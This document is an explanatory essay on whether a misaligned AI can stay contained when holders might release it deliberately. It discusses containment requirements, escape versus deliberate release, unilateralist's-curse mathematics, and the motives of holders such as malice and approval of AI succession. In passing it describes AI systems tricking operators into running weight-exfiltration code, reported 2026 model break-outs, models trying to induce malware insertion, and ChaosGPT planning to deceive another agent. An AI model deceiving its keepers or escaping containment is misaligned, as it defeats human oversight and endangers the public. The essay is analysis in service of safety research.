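# Could a misaligned AI be contained if someone might deliberately release it?

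## What do containment and deliberate release mean?

An AI system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intend, in ways that could cause serious harm. Containment is one proposed safeguard, in which the system's keepers let it act on the outside world only through channels they have approved. Containment can fail because the AI escapes, meaning that it gets out by its own actions against its keepers' wishes. It can also fail through deliberate release, in which a person or institution chooses to deploy the AI, publish it or set it free, whether or not they know it is misaligned.

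People who deliberately release a misaligned model may well not know it is misaligned. The model can write good software and give sound answers for months before anything goes wrong, so its developers may value it and outsiders may want it.

### Weights, copies and hardware

A present-day AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, developers run enormous quantities of text and other data through the program and adjust the weights a little at a time until the output improves. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and often months of work. The resulting weights are stored in a file. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying the file costs very little and leaves the original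 in place, so a developer can lose control of a model while still having its own copy.

Running the model is harder, because the weights have to sit in fast memory while the program uses them, and a single AI chip has room for a few hundred gigabytes at most. A trillion-weight model needs several chips wired together, and running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. But anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without help from the people who trained it, and can decide what to connect it to. Here, a holder is any actor with a working copy of a dangerous AI and the power to release it.

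Some releases are harder to undo than others. A company that sells access to a model over the internet usually keeps the weights on its own servers and can withdraw the service. A model is "open-weight" if the company posts the weights for anyone to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, stress that nobody can recall such a model afterwards. Users can also get round its built-in safeguards by training it a little further or by wording their requests cleverly.

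### What a container does, and what it costs

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives a technical definition of containment with two requirements. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work.) A container must stop the AI from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation, and it must keep the developers' observations of the AI trustworthy during tests. The second requirement is included because developers need tests to find out whether an AI is dangerous, and testing a capable enough AI may itself be dangerous.

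A container for an AI has to do more than cut its internet connection. The AI might signal through radio interference from its own hardware, read deleted files that remain on a disk, or leave itself information between tests, and the container has to block all of these routes. It also has to keep the logs out of the AI's reach, stop the run if the AI triggers a hidden tripwire, and return the machines to a clean state afterwards. No software available in 2016 met all these requirements. Babcock and colleagues proposed several overlapping layers of containment, so that a flaw in one would not be enough to free the AI.

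For deliberate release, the most important point in their paper is a passing remark: "The container provides the mechanism; developers will have to determine policy." The policy determines who may communicate with the AI and how. Even a flawless container only enforces the policy its keepers choose, so they can still release the AI.

An AI's keepers always have a reason to loosen its containment at least partly, because isolation hampers their work. Babcock and colleagues grade containment measures as light, medium or heavy according to how much they do so. An off switch within easy reach barely interferes. Under a heavy measure, keepers might let the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. That would give it little chance to persuade anyone, but it would also make the AI hard to study and nearly useless. Babcock and colleagues doubted that competitive projects would accept such restrictions.

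Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use an extreme example to show the same tension in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an essay from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI whose computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete, they write, is safe but useless. If the AI can talk to one person, Alice, who will build the new technology it designs, she will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't understand. They argue that the AI has then, in effect, acquired her arms and legs. They conclude that letting an unaligned AI affect the world in order to use it gives up the safety of containment.

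That is too strong as a general claim, because some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a small program can verify a mathematical proof written in a suitable form, and a keeper who accepted only such proofs would get real use out of the AI at fairly low risk. Babcock and colleagues are more accurate in describing a trade-off between usefulness and safety. Still, most of what people want from a powerful AI is more like Alice's machine than like a proof, and making the AI more useful widens the channel.

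### Involuntary and voluntary deployment

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives the fullest list of ways a dangerous AI might get into the world. It focuses on "prepotent" AI, whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and in a way that no group of people then living could stop or reverse. An AI could be prepotent without outdoing people at everything. A machine that copied itself fast enough might be unstoppable, just as a virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive its deployment. The ordinary sense of the word also includes an AI that could do grave but survivable damage.

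They sort the scenarios by whether a single team was responsible for the AI, whether that team recognised that it was, or would become, prepotent, and whether the team recognised that it was misaligned. If one team built the AI and recognised both facts, deployment is voluntary if the team permitted it and involuntary if it did not. The table gives an example of each kind of scenario and adds a column, not in their scheme, on whether any person chose to release the AI.

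| How the AI gets out | Example | Did the developers permit it? | Did a person choose to release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | An engineer puts the weights on a public server by mistake | No | No |
| Theft | Hackers copy the AI and put it to work | No | Yes |
| Force | Soldiers seize the data centre and deploy what they find there | No | Yes |
| The AI's own doing | A running copy finds a way to get itself deployed | No | No |
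| Indifference | Developers pursue a goal that will wipe out humanity as a side effect, and do not care | Yes | Yes |
| Malice | An army builds the AI to threaten an enemy and hopes to control it | Yes | Yes |
| Confusion | A bad moral argument persuades the developers to deploy | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns classify theft and force differently. Critch and Krueger wrote for AI developers, so they reasonably grouped together everything that happens against the developers' wishes. Judging whether containment will last requires a different division, because a thief who deploys a stolen model has decided to release it, whereas an AI that slips out through a software flaw gets out without anyone's decision. Accidents are mistakes, separate from both escapes and deliberate releases, and better procedures can make them rarer.

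Deliberate release also includes a case that voluntary deployment does not. A company that publishes a misaligned model believing it is safe still releases the model on purpose. This case is not in the table because Critch and Krueger class it as unrecognised misalignment. They note that the AI itself might have deceived its developers about its safety.

Their scheme covers some disasters in which no containment fails. An AI that is harmless when its developers deploy it may become dangerous later, through its interactions with the world or because a war has left people less able to control it. A dangerous AI may also arise from the work of two groups that never had one to contain. One group deploys a system that lacks some crucial ability, the other publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the system finds the algorithm and uses it.

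### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

In 2026, news reports began to use "rogue AI" for several different things. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four of them. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to other people's computer systems, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals do. Breaking out means that an AI gets past the limits of the environment its developers are running it in. Both had happened by October 2026, when Sourbut wrote. The running example is the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, trace to models that OpenAI was testing internally. The other two types are full escape and insider infiltration, in which an AI would work from a trusted position inside an organisation. Sourbut regards both as hypothetical,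 though perhaps not far off.

A model whose operators have given it an internet connection can break into a company's systems without escaping its own environment. A model that breaks out of a test environment while its weights stay on the developer's machines is still within the developer's reach, at least for a time. Full escape, on the natural reading of the term, requires a working copy on hardware that the operators do not control. To achieve that alone, an AI would have to move its weights past security, find chips to run on, and keep the chips' owner from noticing or objecting. A person who decides to release the AI can do all of this for it.

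### Mixed cases

An AI that talks its keeper into opening the container is the hardest case to classify. Babcock and colleagues warn that a clever enough AI might "convince or trick" an operator, and these are different events. If the AI hands over code that it calls harmless, and the operator runs it without knowing that it will send the weights to an outside machine, the operator has been tricked and the AI has escaped. An operator who has been convinced knows what opening the container means and has come to think it right. That is a deliberate release, even if the operator's reasons are terrible or the operator doesn't know the AI's goals.

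Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol tried to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project. The evidence on persuasion is older and weaker. Yudkowsky, playing the AI in a private text chat, persuaded the person playing the gatekeeper to let him out, even though the gatekeeper lost $20 as a result. Babcock and colleagues report that others have replicated the result. These were games, and a gatekeeper with only $20 to lose is a poor model of one who believes the world is at stake. On the other hand, the "AI" in these games was only a human. Even a container that works perfectly doesn't prevent persuasion, because it happens in a conversation the keepers have approved.

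When a thief steals a model without knowing it is misaligned, the theft and the release are separate acts. The theft is exfiltration, which means copying the weights without permission from where the developers keep them. The thief may then leave the copy unused on a drive or run it in a container of their own. In either case, a second party now holds the model, but nothing worse has happened yet. Release happens when the thief puts the model to work. The thief will probably not have the developers' test results, and would then make that decision knowing less about the danger than the people who had decided against it.

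Governments complicate containment because they can order a company to deploy a powerful model that it suspects is misaligned and wants to contain. In Critch and Krueger's scheme, the deployment is involuntary if officials seize the model, voluntary if the government's own laboratory built it and knows the danger, and a case of unrecognised misalignment if the laboratory sincerely believes the model is safe. For containment, the three cases are the same, because in each an institution with the power to release the model decided to do so. The engineers' objections help contain the model only if they can stop the order from taking effect.

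### The question about people

Suppose the technical problem is solved. The container holds a misaligned AI capable of serious harm, and it blocks every channel its keepers have not approved for as long as they maintain the container. The AI can still get out if someone with authority over the container approves its release, or if someone takes a copy and runs it elsewhere. The question is whether all the people and institutions with that power will keep the AI contained for as long as it remains dangerous.

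The supposition is generous, given that AI systems broke out of their test environments in 2026. It is still useful because it isolates the question of whether someone will release the AI deliberately, which engineering alone cannot answer. A better sandbox does not stop a board of directors from voting to launch the product or a minister from signing the order. The risk depends heavily on how many people could make such a decision and how long all of them would have to keep declining.

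## Why might one uncooperative actor be enough to defeat containment?

The keepers of a misaligned AI can do everything right and still protect nobody, if someone else has a copy and lets it out. The argument that this will happen sooner or later has four premises:

1. Several actors will come to hold the AI, or another AI just as dangerous.
2. Each of them can release it without the others' consent.
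3. At least one of them will eventually choose to.
4. Nobody can undo a release.

If all four premises are true, containment eventually fails for good, however careful the other holders are. The second follows almost directly from the definition of a holder, and the other three are empirical. The number of holders will depend on theft, copying and how fast rivals catch up, and whether a release is permanent depends on what people could do about an AI already at large. The third premise is a prediction about human choices, and it is less certain than people who find the argument persuasive tend to think. They reason that with enough actors and enough time somebody is bound to release the AI, but the mathematics behind that intuition, though correct, supports a weaker conclusion.

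### How small chances add up

Suppose there are n holders, and each has the same probability p of releasing the AI in any given year, whatever the others do. One holder refrains for a year with probability 1 − p. For all n holders to refrain for T years, that has to happen nT times over, so the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

Over ten years, the formula gives these results:

| Number of holders | p = 0.1% a year | p = 1% a year | p = 5% a year |
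|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Nobody has measured p for a dangerous AI, so the figures in the table are only illustrations. With five holders, the ten-year risk ranges from 5% to 92% across the table's plausible-looking values of p. Any single figure for the chance of release therefore mostly reflects a guess about p.

Holders would also differ in how careful they are. Suppose four of the five each have a 0.1% chance of a release per year, and the fifth, who is reckless, has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one release in ten years is then about 42%. The reckless holder alone would create a 40% chance, so even perfect care by the other four would only lower the total from 42% to 40%.

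The formula assumes that the holders decide independently, which is unrealistic because they would read the same research and face similar commercial and political pressures. In the extreme case, five holders who always made the same choice would count as one, and at 1% a year the ten-year risk would fall from 39% to 10%. Uncertainty about how tempting release will be creates a milder correlation. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% for everybody or 1.9% for everybody, so that it still averages 1%. The ten-year risk then falls from 39% to 33% for five holders, and from 99% to 70% for fifty, because there is a good chance that hardly anyone wants to release the AI. But correlation also means that a war or a commercial panic that pushes one holder towards release is likely to push the others at the same moment.

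The number of holders (n) and each holder's yearly chance of releasing the AI (p) would not stay fixed either. If n started at five and doubled every year, with p at 1%, the risk over five years would be 79%, against 22% if n had stayed at five. If instead n stayed at five and p started at 1% but halved every year, perhaps because evidence of the danger accumulated, the total risk would never reach 10%, even if the holders kept the AI forever. Assuming independence, eventual release is certain only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. The claim that somebody will eventually release the AI therefore needs evidence about how n and p will change.

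### The unilateralist's curse

Malice or greed could lead a holder to release a dangerous AI, but neither is necessary. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that people who care only about the common good will still act too often when each of them can act alone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, N actors each decide whether to take the same step, here releasing an AI. The step has a true value V, which nobody knows and which is the same whoever takes it. Each actor's estimate of V equals V plus an independent random error, and the actor takes the step if the estimate is above zero. When V is negative, the step is harmful, and an actor wrongly takes it if the error is larger than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance that a given actor goes wrong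 is 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of the N does is 1 − F(−V)^N. This is the holders' formula for a single round of decisions, where p is the chance that an actor honestly misjudges the step.

For example, suppose the true value of a release is −1, and each actor's estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of overestimating by more than 1 and mistakenly releasing the AI. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 58% with five actors, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty.

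No actor in this example is biased, and the average of their estimates gets more accurate as the group grows. But the most optimistic member decides for everybody, so harmful releases happen much too often. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth. A beneficial release, with a true value of +1, would nearly always happen, because all five actors would have to underestimate it badly to prevent it, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand.

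The size of the effect depends on how obvious the harm is. If the true value is −3, with the same errors, a single actor mistakenly releases the AI about once in 740 times, and even fifty actors produce a mistaken release only 6.5% of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, includes a short proof that the chance of a mistaken release approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be and the harm exceeds that limit.

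The harm from a misaligned AI may be far from obvious. If the AI behaves well in tests, every holder sees the same good behaviour and errs towards optimism. The 2013 version treats a shared optimistic bias as a separate problem from the curse, because it can lead even a lone actor to go ahead. A group of holders could face both problems at once.

History has examples of a single actor being enough, though some are hard to judge. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm", and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. The four governments thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works had all kept the design secret, but in the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it. The staff believed that nuclear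 secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to tell whether they were wrong.

### Do people behave this way?

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested this with eight experiments (1,518 participants) and three supplementary studies (847 participants). In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges said what they would do in a given scenario. In others, members of the public played games for money. In every case, the people who could impose an outcome on the group shared a goal but had different information about whether the outcome would serve it.

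*Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of the games, has two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a prize. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses to impose box B. Each player privately receives a clue pointing to one box and the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the clue is right. A player in a large group should demand a much stronger clue before imposing B, because someone in the group is likely to have a strong but misleading one.

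Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an outcome when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back from an outcome that looked good to them. The first tendency was usually stronger, so groups imposed outcomes too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess only when few people could impose an outcome and they knew the stakes were high.

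Baldava's simulation gives rough numbers, using curves fitted loosely to the experimental data. In a group of three, the simulated players impose box B when they are about 76% sure, close to the ideal threshold of 75%. In a group of fifty, the ideal threshold rises to about 97%, but the simulated players still act when they are 77% sure. These figures are Baldava's approximations, not results that Lewis and colleagues reported.

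Saying what one would do in a scenario, or playing for small sums, is very different from deciding whether to release an AI that might kill people. But the participants included members of some of the professions that would make that decision, and the finding about small groups is encouraging for the period when only a few developers hold the most capable models. It would be less encouraging once fifty groups held them, because each could tell themselves that someone else was about to release one anyway.

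### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. One way is to pool information first, though people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. Another is to let the group decide while keeping one's own opinion, which they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought".

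Even a crude rule about who decides lowers the risk. If only the tallest of the five actors in the example may decide, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to 16%, the same as for one actor. If the five take a majority vote and all obey it, the chance is about 3%. If all five must agree to a release, it is about 0.01%, but one pessimist could then block a good release. A unanimity rule is feasible inside a single company, but when several companies or countries each have their own copy, nothing physically stops one that loses the vote from releasing it anyway.

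Voluntary restraint has a precedent. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the risks. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The scientists shared a profession and a country, and they gave up less than a year of research. Holders of a misaligned AI might be rivals, and they would have to refrain from releasing it for as long as it stayed dangerous.

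Bostrom and colleagues also note that a vote among those able to act can be skewed, because people who thought the technology a bad idea may never have acquired it and so have no vote. They consider five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to be bound by a vote, while the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. The main difficulty for containment is an actor like the fifth nation. The principle of conformity can restrain holders who mean well and are willing to be outvoted, which could remove a large part of the risk, but it has no effect on a holder who refuses to cooperate.

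### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A better-known version of the argument centres on a holder who wants destruction. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

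Three features define that condition. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from breaking the law. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

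The main illustration is Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other scientists would have found it independently. A government could have closed the physics departments, but people would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Bans on glass and batteries would have come too late or been evaded. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. In a population of billions,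 that would mean thousands of people, and many cities would be destroyed.

The more damage a single use of a technology can do, the harder the technology can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

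Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) names a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that technologies which make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen points out that neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern all the technologies people might ever invent. Bostrom's hypothesis is therefore a reason to look for dangerous technologies, but not evidence that any particular technology is dangerous.

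### Is a misaligned AI like an easy nuke?

In one respect the AI is much less dangerous than Bostrom's easy nukes, because few people have the hardware to train a leading model or run one at scale. Suppose that five developers each have a thousand employees able to release a model, and that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which is Bostrom's figure. If those employees were a random sample of humanity, the chance that at least one belonged to the residual would be about 0.5%. Developers can also screen their staff, which nobody can do for the whole population. The comparison with easy nukes would fit only if powerful models became cheap to build or copy.

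A misaligned AI is also more dangerous than a nuclear weapon in that someone could release it without wanting to cause a catastrophe. A company could easily mistake a misaligned model for a useful product, whereas nobody detonates a nuclear weapon in a city by making that mistake. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies that do their damage by accident, when even well-coordinated people wrongly judge that the benefits outweigh the risks, as with a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Another of his categories covers cases in which powerful actors have strong incentives to do something ruinous. In a note to the paper, he puts a race to build superintelligent AI in this category, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

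So at first a misaligned AI would probably have far fewer holders than an easy nuke would have users, but each would be much more likely to use it. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10%, because enough destructive people would usually remain. Changing minds reduces the risk far more when there are few holders. Halving p, each holder's annual chance of releasing the AI, from 1% to 0.5% lowers the ten-year risk from 39% to 22% for five holders, but only from 99% to 92% for fifty.

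The comparison also depends on how much harm one release can do. If a single copy of a misaligned AI could spread beyond anyone's control, it would be more like the germ than the bomb. If people could find and shut down the released copies, one uncooperative holder would cause an emergency, perhaps a terrible one, but would not permanently defeat containment.

### Would sensible holders restrain themselves?

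The unilateralist's curse affects actors who simply trust their own estimates, and a good objection is that rational people would not do this. Experienced auction bidders know about the winner's curse and bid less than they think the prize is worth. Holders of an AI could be similarly cautious. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and calculate that in one simple case each of four actors should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. In the earlier example, where the true value is −1, this would cut the chance of a harmful release by any of the four actors from about 50% to 9%.

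Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each of five holders runs a private test that is right 75% of the time. One holder's test comes out "safe". That holder's decision matters only if the other four don't release the AI, since otherwise it gets out anyway. If they held back because their own tests came out "harmful", the four results against one make the odds 27 to 1 that the AI is harmful, so the holder should not release it.

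But if all five reason like this, they will all refrain whatever their tests show, so the others' restraint carries no information. A holder with a favourable test then has only that test to go on, and it favours release. The stable solution is to act on a favourable test only some of the time, and less often the more holders there are. If a harmful release and a missed benefit are equally bad, each of the five should act on a favourable test about 43% of the time. A harmful AI then gets out with a probability of 43%, compared with 76% if they all trusted their tests. With fifty holders, the risk stays at about 42% if they follow the stable solution, but release is practically certain if they all trust their tests.

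So the curse does not mathematically guarantee disaster, even in a very large group. The result is better still if a harmful release is more than three times as bad as missing out on a safe one, because holders who reason correctly will then never release the AI based on a test that is right only 75% of the time.

However, this restraint depends on the holders wanting the same outcome and having a fair idea of how many others there are. They also have to be good at an unfamiliar kind of reasoning, and the participants Lewis and colleagues studied usually were not cautious enough. The objection seriously weakens the case that well-meaning holders will release a misaligned AI by mistake, but it doesn't apply to a holder who expects to profit from the release and cares little about the harm to others.

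### When acting alone is right

Another objection is that the principle of conformity would have prevented a lot of progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede in the 2013 version that it might have required Galileo to stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The principle also seems to count against Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, because most people with access to the papers presumably thought that nobody should leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included the public, not just officials with security clearance.

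A majority view can also rest on few independent judgements. A comment under *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10% follow many different gurus and all agree that the first is wrong. A vote would favour the first guru, although the minority view has more independent judgements behind it. Similarly, if several AI developers rely on the same flawed safety test, their votes are not independent. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) observes that people often associate unilateral projects with wealth and technology, because both extend what one person can do, as when billionaires pay for research into longer life. It would be a loss if such work needed everyone's agreement to begin.

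These are good reasons not to adopt conformity as a general rule, but they give little support to releasing a possibly misaligned AI. The curse is worst when an action is irreversible, as a release may be, whereas a scientist who publishes a mistaken theory does damage that others can repair. Some unilateral acts would help containment. An employee who reveals that a company is hiding evidence of misalignment acts alone, as Ellsberg did, and may stop a release that the company's managers all approved.

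### The cost of watching everyone

If a few people would destroy civilisation given the means, and nobody can deter them, the remaining option is to stop them in time. Bostrom argues that protection against every kind of black ball would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

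Bostrom recognises that the loss of liberty could be enormous. Such a system could protect a despotic government from rebellion or help an intolerant majority to impose its views. A world government might fall to a harmful ideology and then prevent anyone from trying an alternative. Even if officials built a surveillance system and left it switched off, a later regime could turn it on. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

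Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could produce more people who want to destroy civilisation. The apocalyptic residual can grow, since oppression may drive some people into it. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance gradually became totalitarian, it could radicalise more people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. A fictional example is weak evidence for this, and Ćirković calls for further research. But the argument is a fair objection to any calculation that treats p as a constant, including the holders' formula, because measures meant to lower p may raise it.

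Ćirković also thinks the urn is a crude picture of technology. Inventions build on one another, so researchers could try to map which ones are within reach and spot the dangerous ones before anyone makes them. Ćirković proposes adding this mapping, along with efforts to deradicalise people, to Bostrom's remedies. For AI, part of the map already exists because developers know roughly what they are trying to build, though they are much less sure whether it will be misaligned.

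Nielsen is also repelled by the panopticon, but asks whether people could design surveillance with strong enough guarantees to protect liberty while still catching catastrophic threats. Nielsen calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though the proposal is still a sketch. Nielsen proposes it because methods for building provably safe AI help only if the people building AI choose to use them, which is directly relevant to containment.

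If a misaligned AI had few holders, though, inspectors could watch a small number of developers and data centres instead of everyone on Earth. This would be intrusive only for the companies. Bostrom recommends starting with limited measures of this kind in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. These measures would become less effective as the number of holders grew.

The argument from one uncooperative actor therefore shows that the risk of release rises with the number of holders, each holder's yearly chance of releasing the AI, and time. It does not show that release is certain, because the number of holders may stay small and their willingness to release the AI may fall. But even a low yearly chance adds up, so containing a misaligned AI indefinitely requires either that this chance keep falling or that someone make the AI harmless before the cumulative risk grows too large.

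## Which people or companies might release a misaligned AI, and why?

What the holder of a misaligned AI wants and believes mostly determines how likely they are to release it. Many people have some reason to want a powerful AI released, or at least kept running, but very few can access the weights of a leading model, and most of those few work for the company that trained it. A motive that is common in the general population may therefore matter less than one that is rare overall but common among a few thousand engineers and executives.

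### Malice

In April 2023, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4, a user of Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out its own steps towards a goal, told an AI to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), the AI, called ChaosGPT, searched Google for the most destructive weapons and picked out the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. It tried to enlist a second AI agent, which replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive that agent, failed, and went back to searching Google. When Vice wrote about it, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

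The user may have been joking, and did not have a dangerous AI to release. ChaosGPT's models ran on OpenAI's servers, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* pointed out that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to use such weapons. Agents are far more capable now, and somebody will probably give them the same instruction.

ChaosGPT was also doing what its user asked. A person who wants to kill particular people, or to get rich by crime, has good reason to prefer an obedient AI to a misaligned one, which might ignore the plan or turn on its owner. Knowingly releasing a misaligned AI would appeal mainly to people who want destruction in general. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) begins its account of malicious use with one such group, the cult Aum Shinrikyo. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with poison, killing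 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, in the hope of bringing about the end of the world.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3% of the population, and that people who lose their livelihoods to AI may want revenge. The 3% figure is a poor guide to this risk, because lacking empathy is very different from wanting everybody dead. If one person in a million is destructive, as Bostrom guessed, the chance that five developers with a thousand employees each have even one on their staff is 0.5%. If the rate were one in ten thousand, the chance would be 39%. Malice is probably a minor danger while only a few developers with screened staff hold the weights, but a serious one if anybody can download them.

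### Approval of AI succession

Some people think that AI will replace humanity and that this would not be a tragedy. Hendrycks and colleagues quote two eminent AI researchers who express such views. Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that "in the long run, humans will not remain the crown of creation", and he finds grandeur in being a tiny part of a universe that is growing more complex. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, says that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist succession", although AIs "could displace us from existence". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called it "speciesist" to want humans to stay in control.

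Someone might release an AI because they think controlling it is wrong, not simply because they dislike humans. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. He adds that he sees nothing sacred in human DNA. If minds matter because of what they can understand and create, not because of their species, then keeping a wiser mind under permanent control seems unjust and probably futile.

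A person can want AI to replace humanity and still refuse to release a particular dangerous AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, told a guest who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Anyone who wants a worthy successor has a strong reason to contain a misaligned AI, since its goals might be trivial or cruel. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. It also mentions more extreme positions, such as that of Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI "Godhead".

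The more likely problem is that successionists would demand less evidence of safety. Suppose someone who controls an AI releases it whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as a success would be good should refuse if the chance of misalignment is above 0.1%. Someone who thinks it would be only ten times as bad, because AIs would carry on in our place, would accept a chance of up to 9%.

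Few people hold these views, but some who do are unusually well placed to act on them. Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019 but kept a large share of the shareholder votes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe accelerationism, the wish to develop AI as fast as possible and without restrictions, as "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and executives, but give no count. No successionist is known to have tried to release a dangerous model.

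### Release as a warning

People who fear AI may also want to release a misaligned model. After a series of break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026, some argued that models will keep improving, that nobody is likely to solve alignment soon, and that disasters are therefore inevitable. In their view, an early disaster would do less damage because the model would be weaker, and it might frighten the public into demanding action. They also argued that a dangerous model may do more harm in secret than in public, because its developer can use it to speed up research and build something worse. Someone could accept all this and still think it immoral to rush a launch, and ask only that critics stop urging companies to hold their models back.

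The worry about secret use is valid. But a disaster meant as a warning has to be severe enough to change policy but mild enough to survive, and a person who publishes a model's weights cannot control how severe it will be or take the weights back. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about how little harm the release will do.

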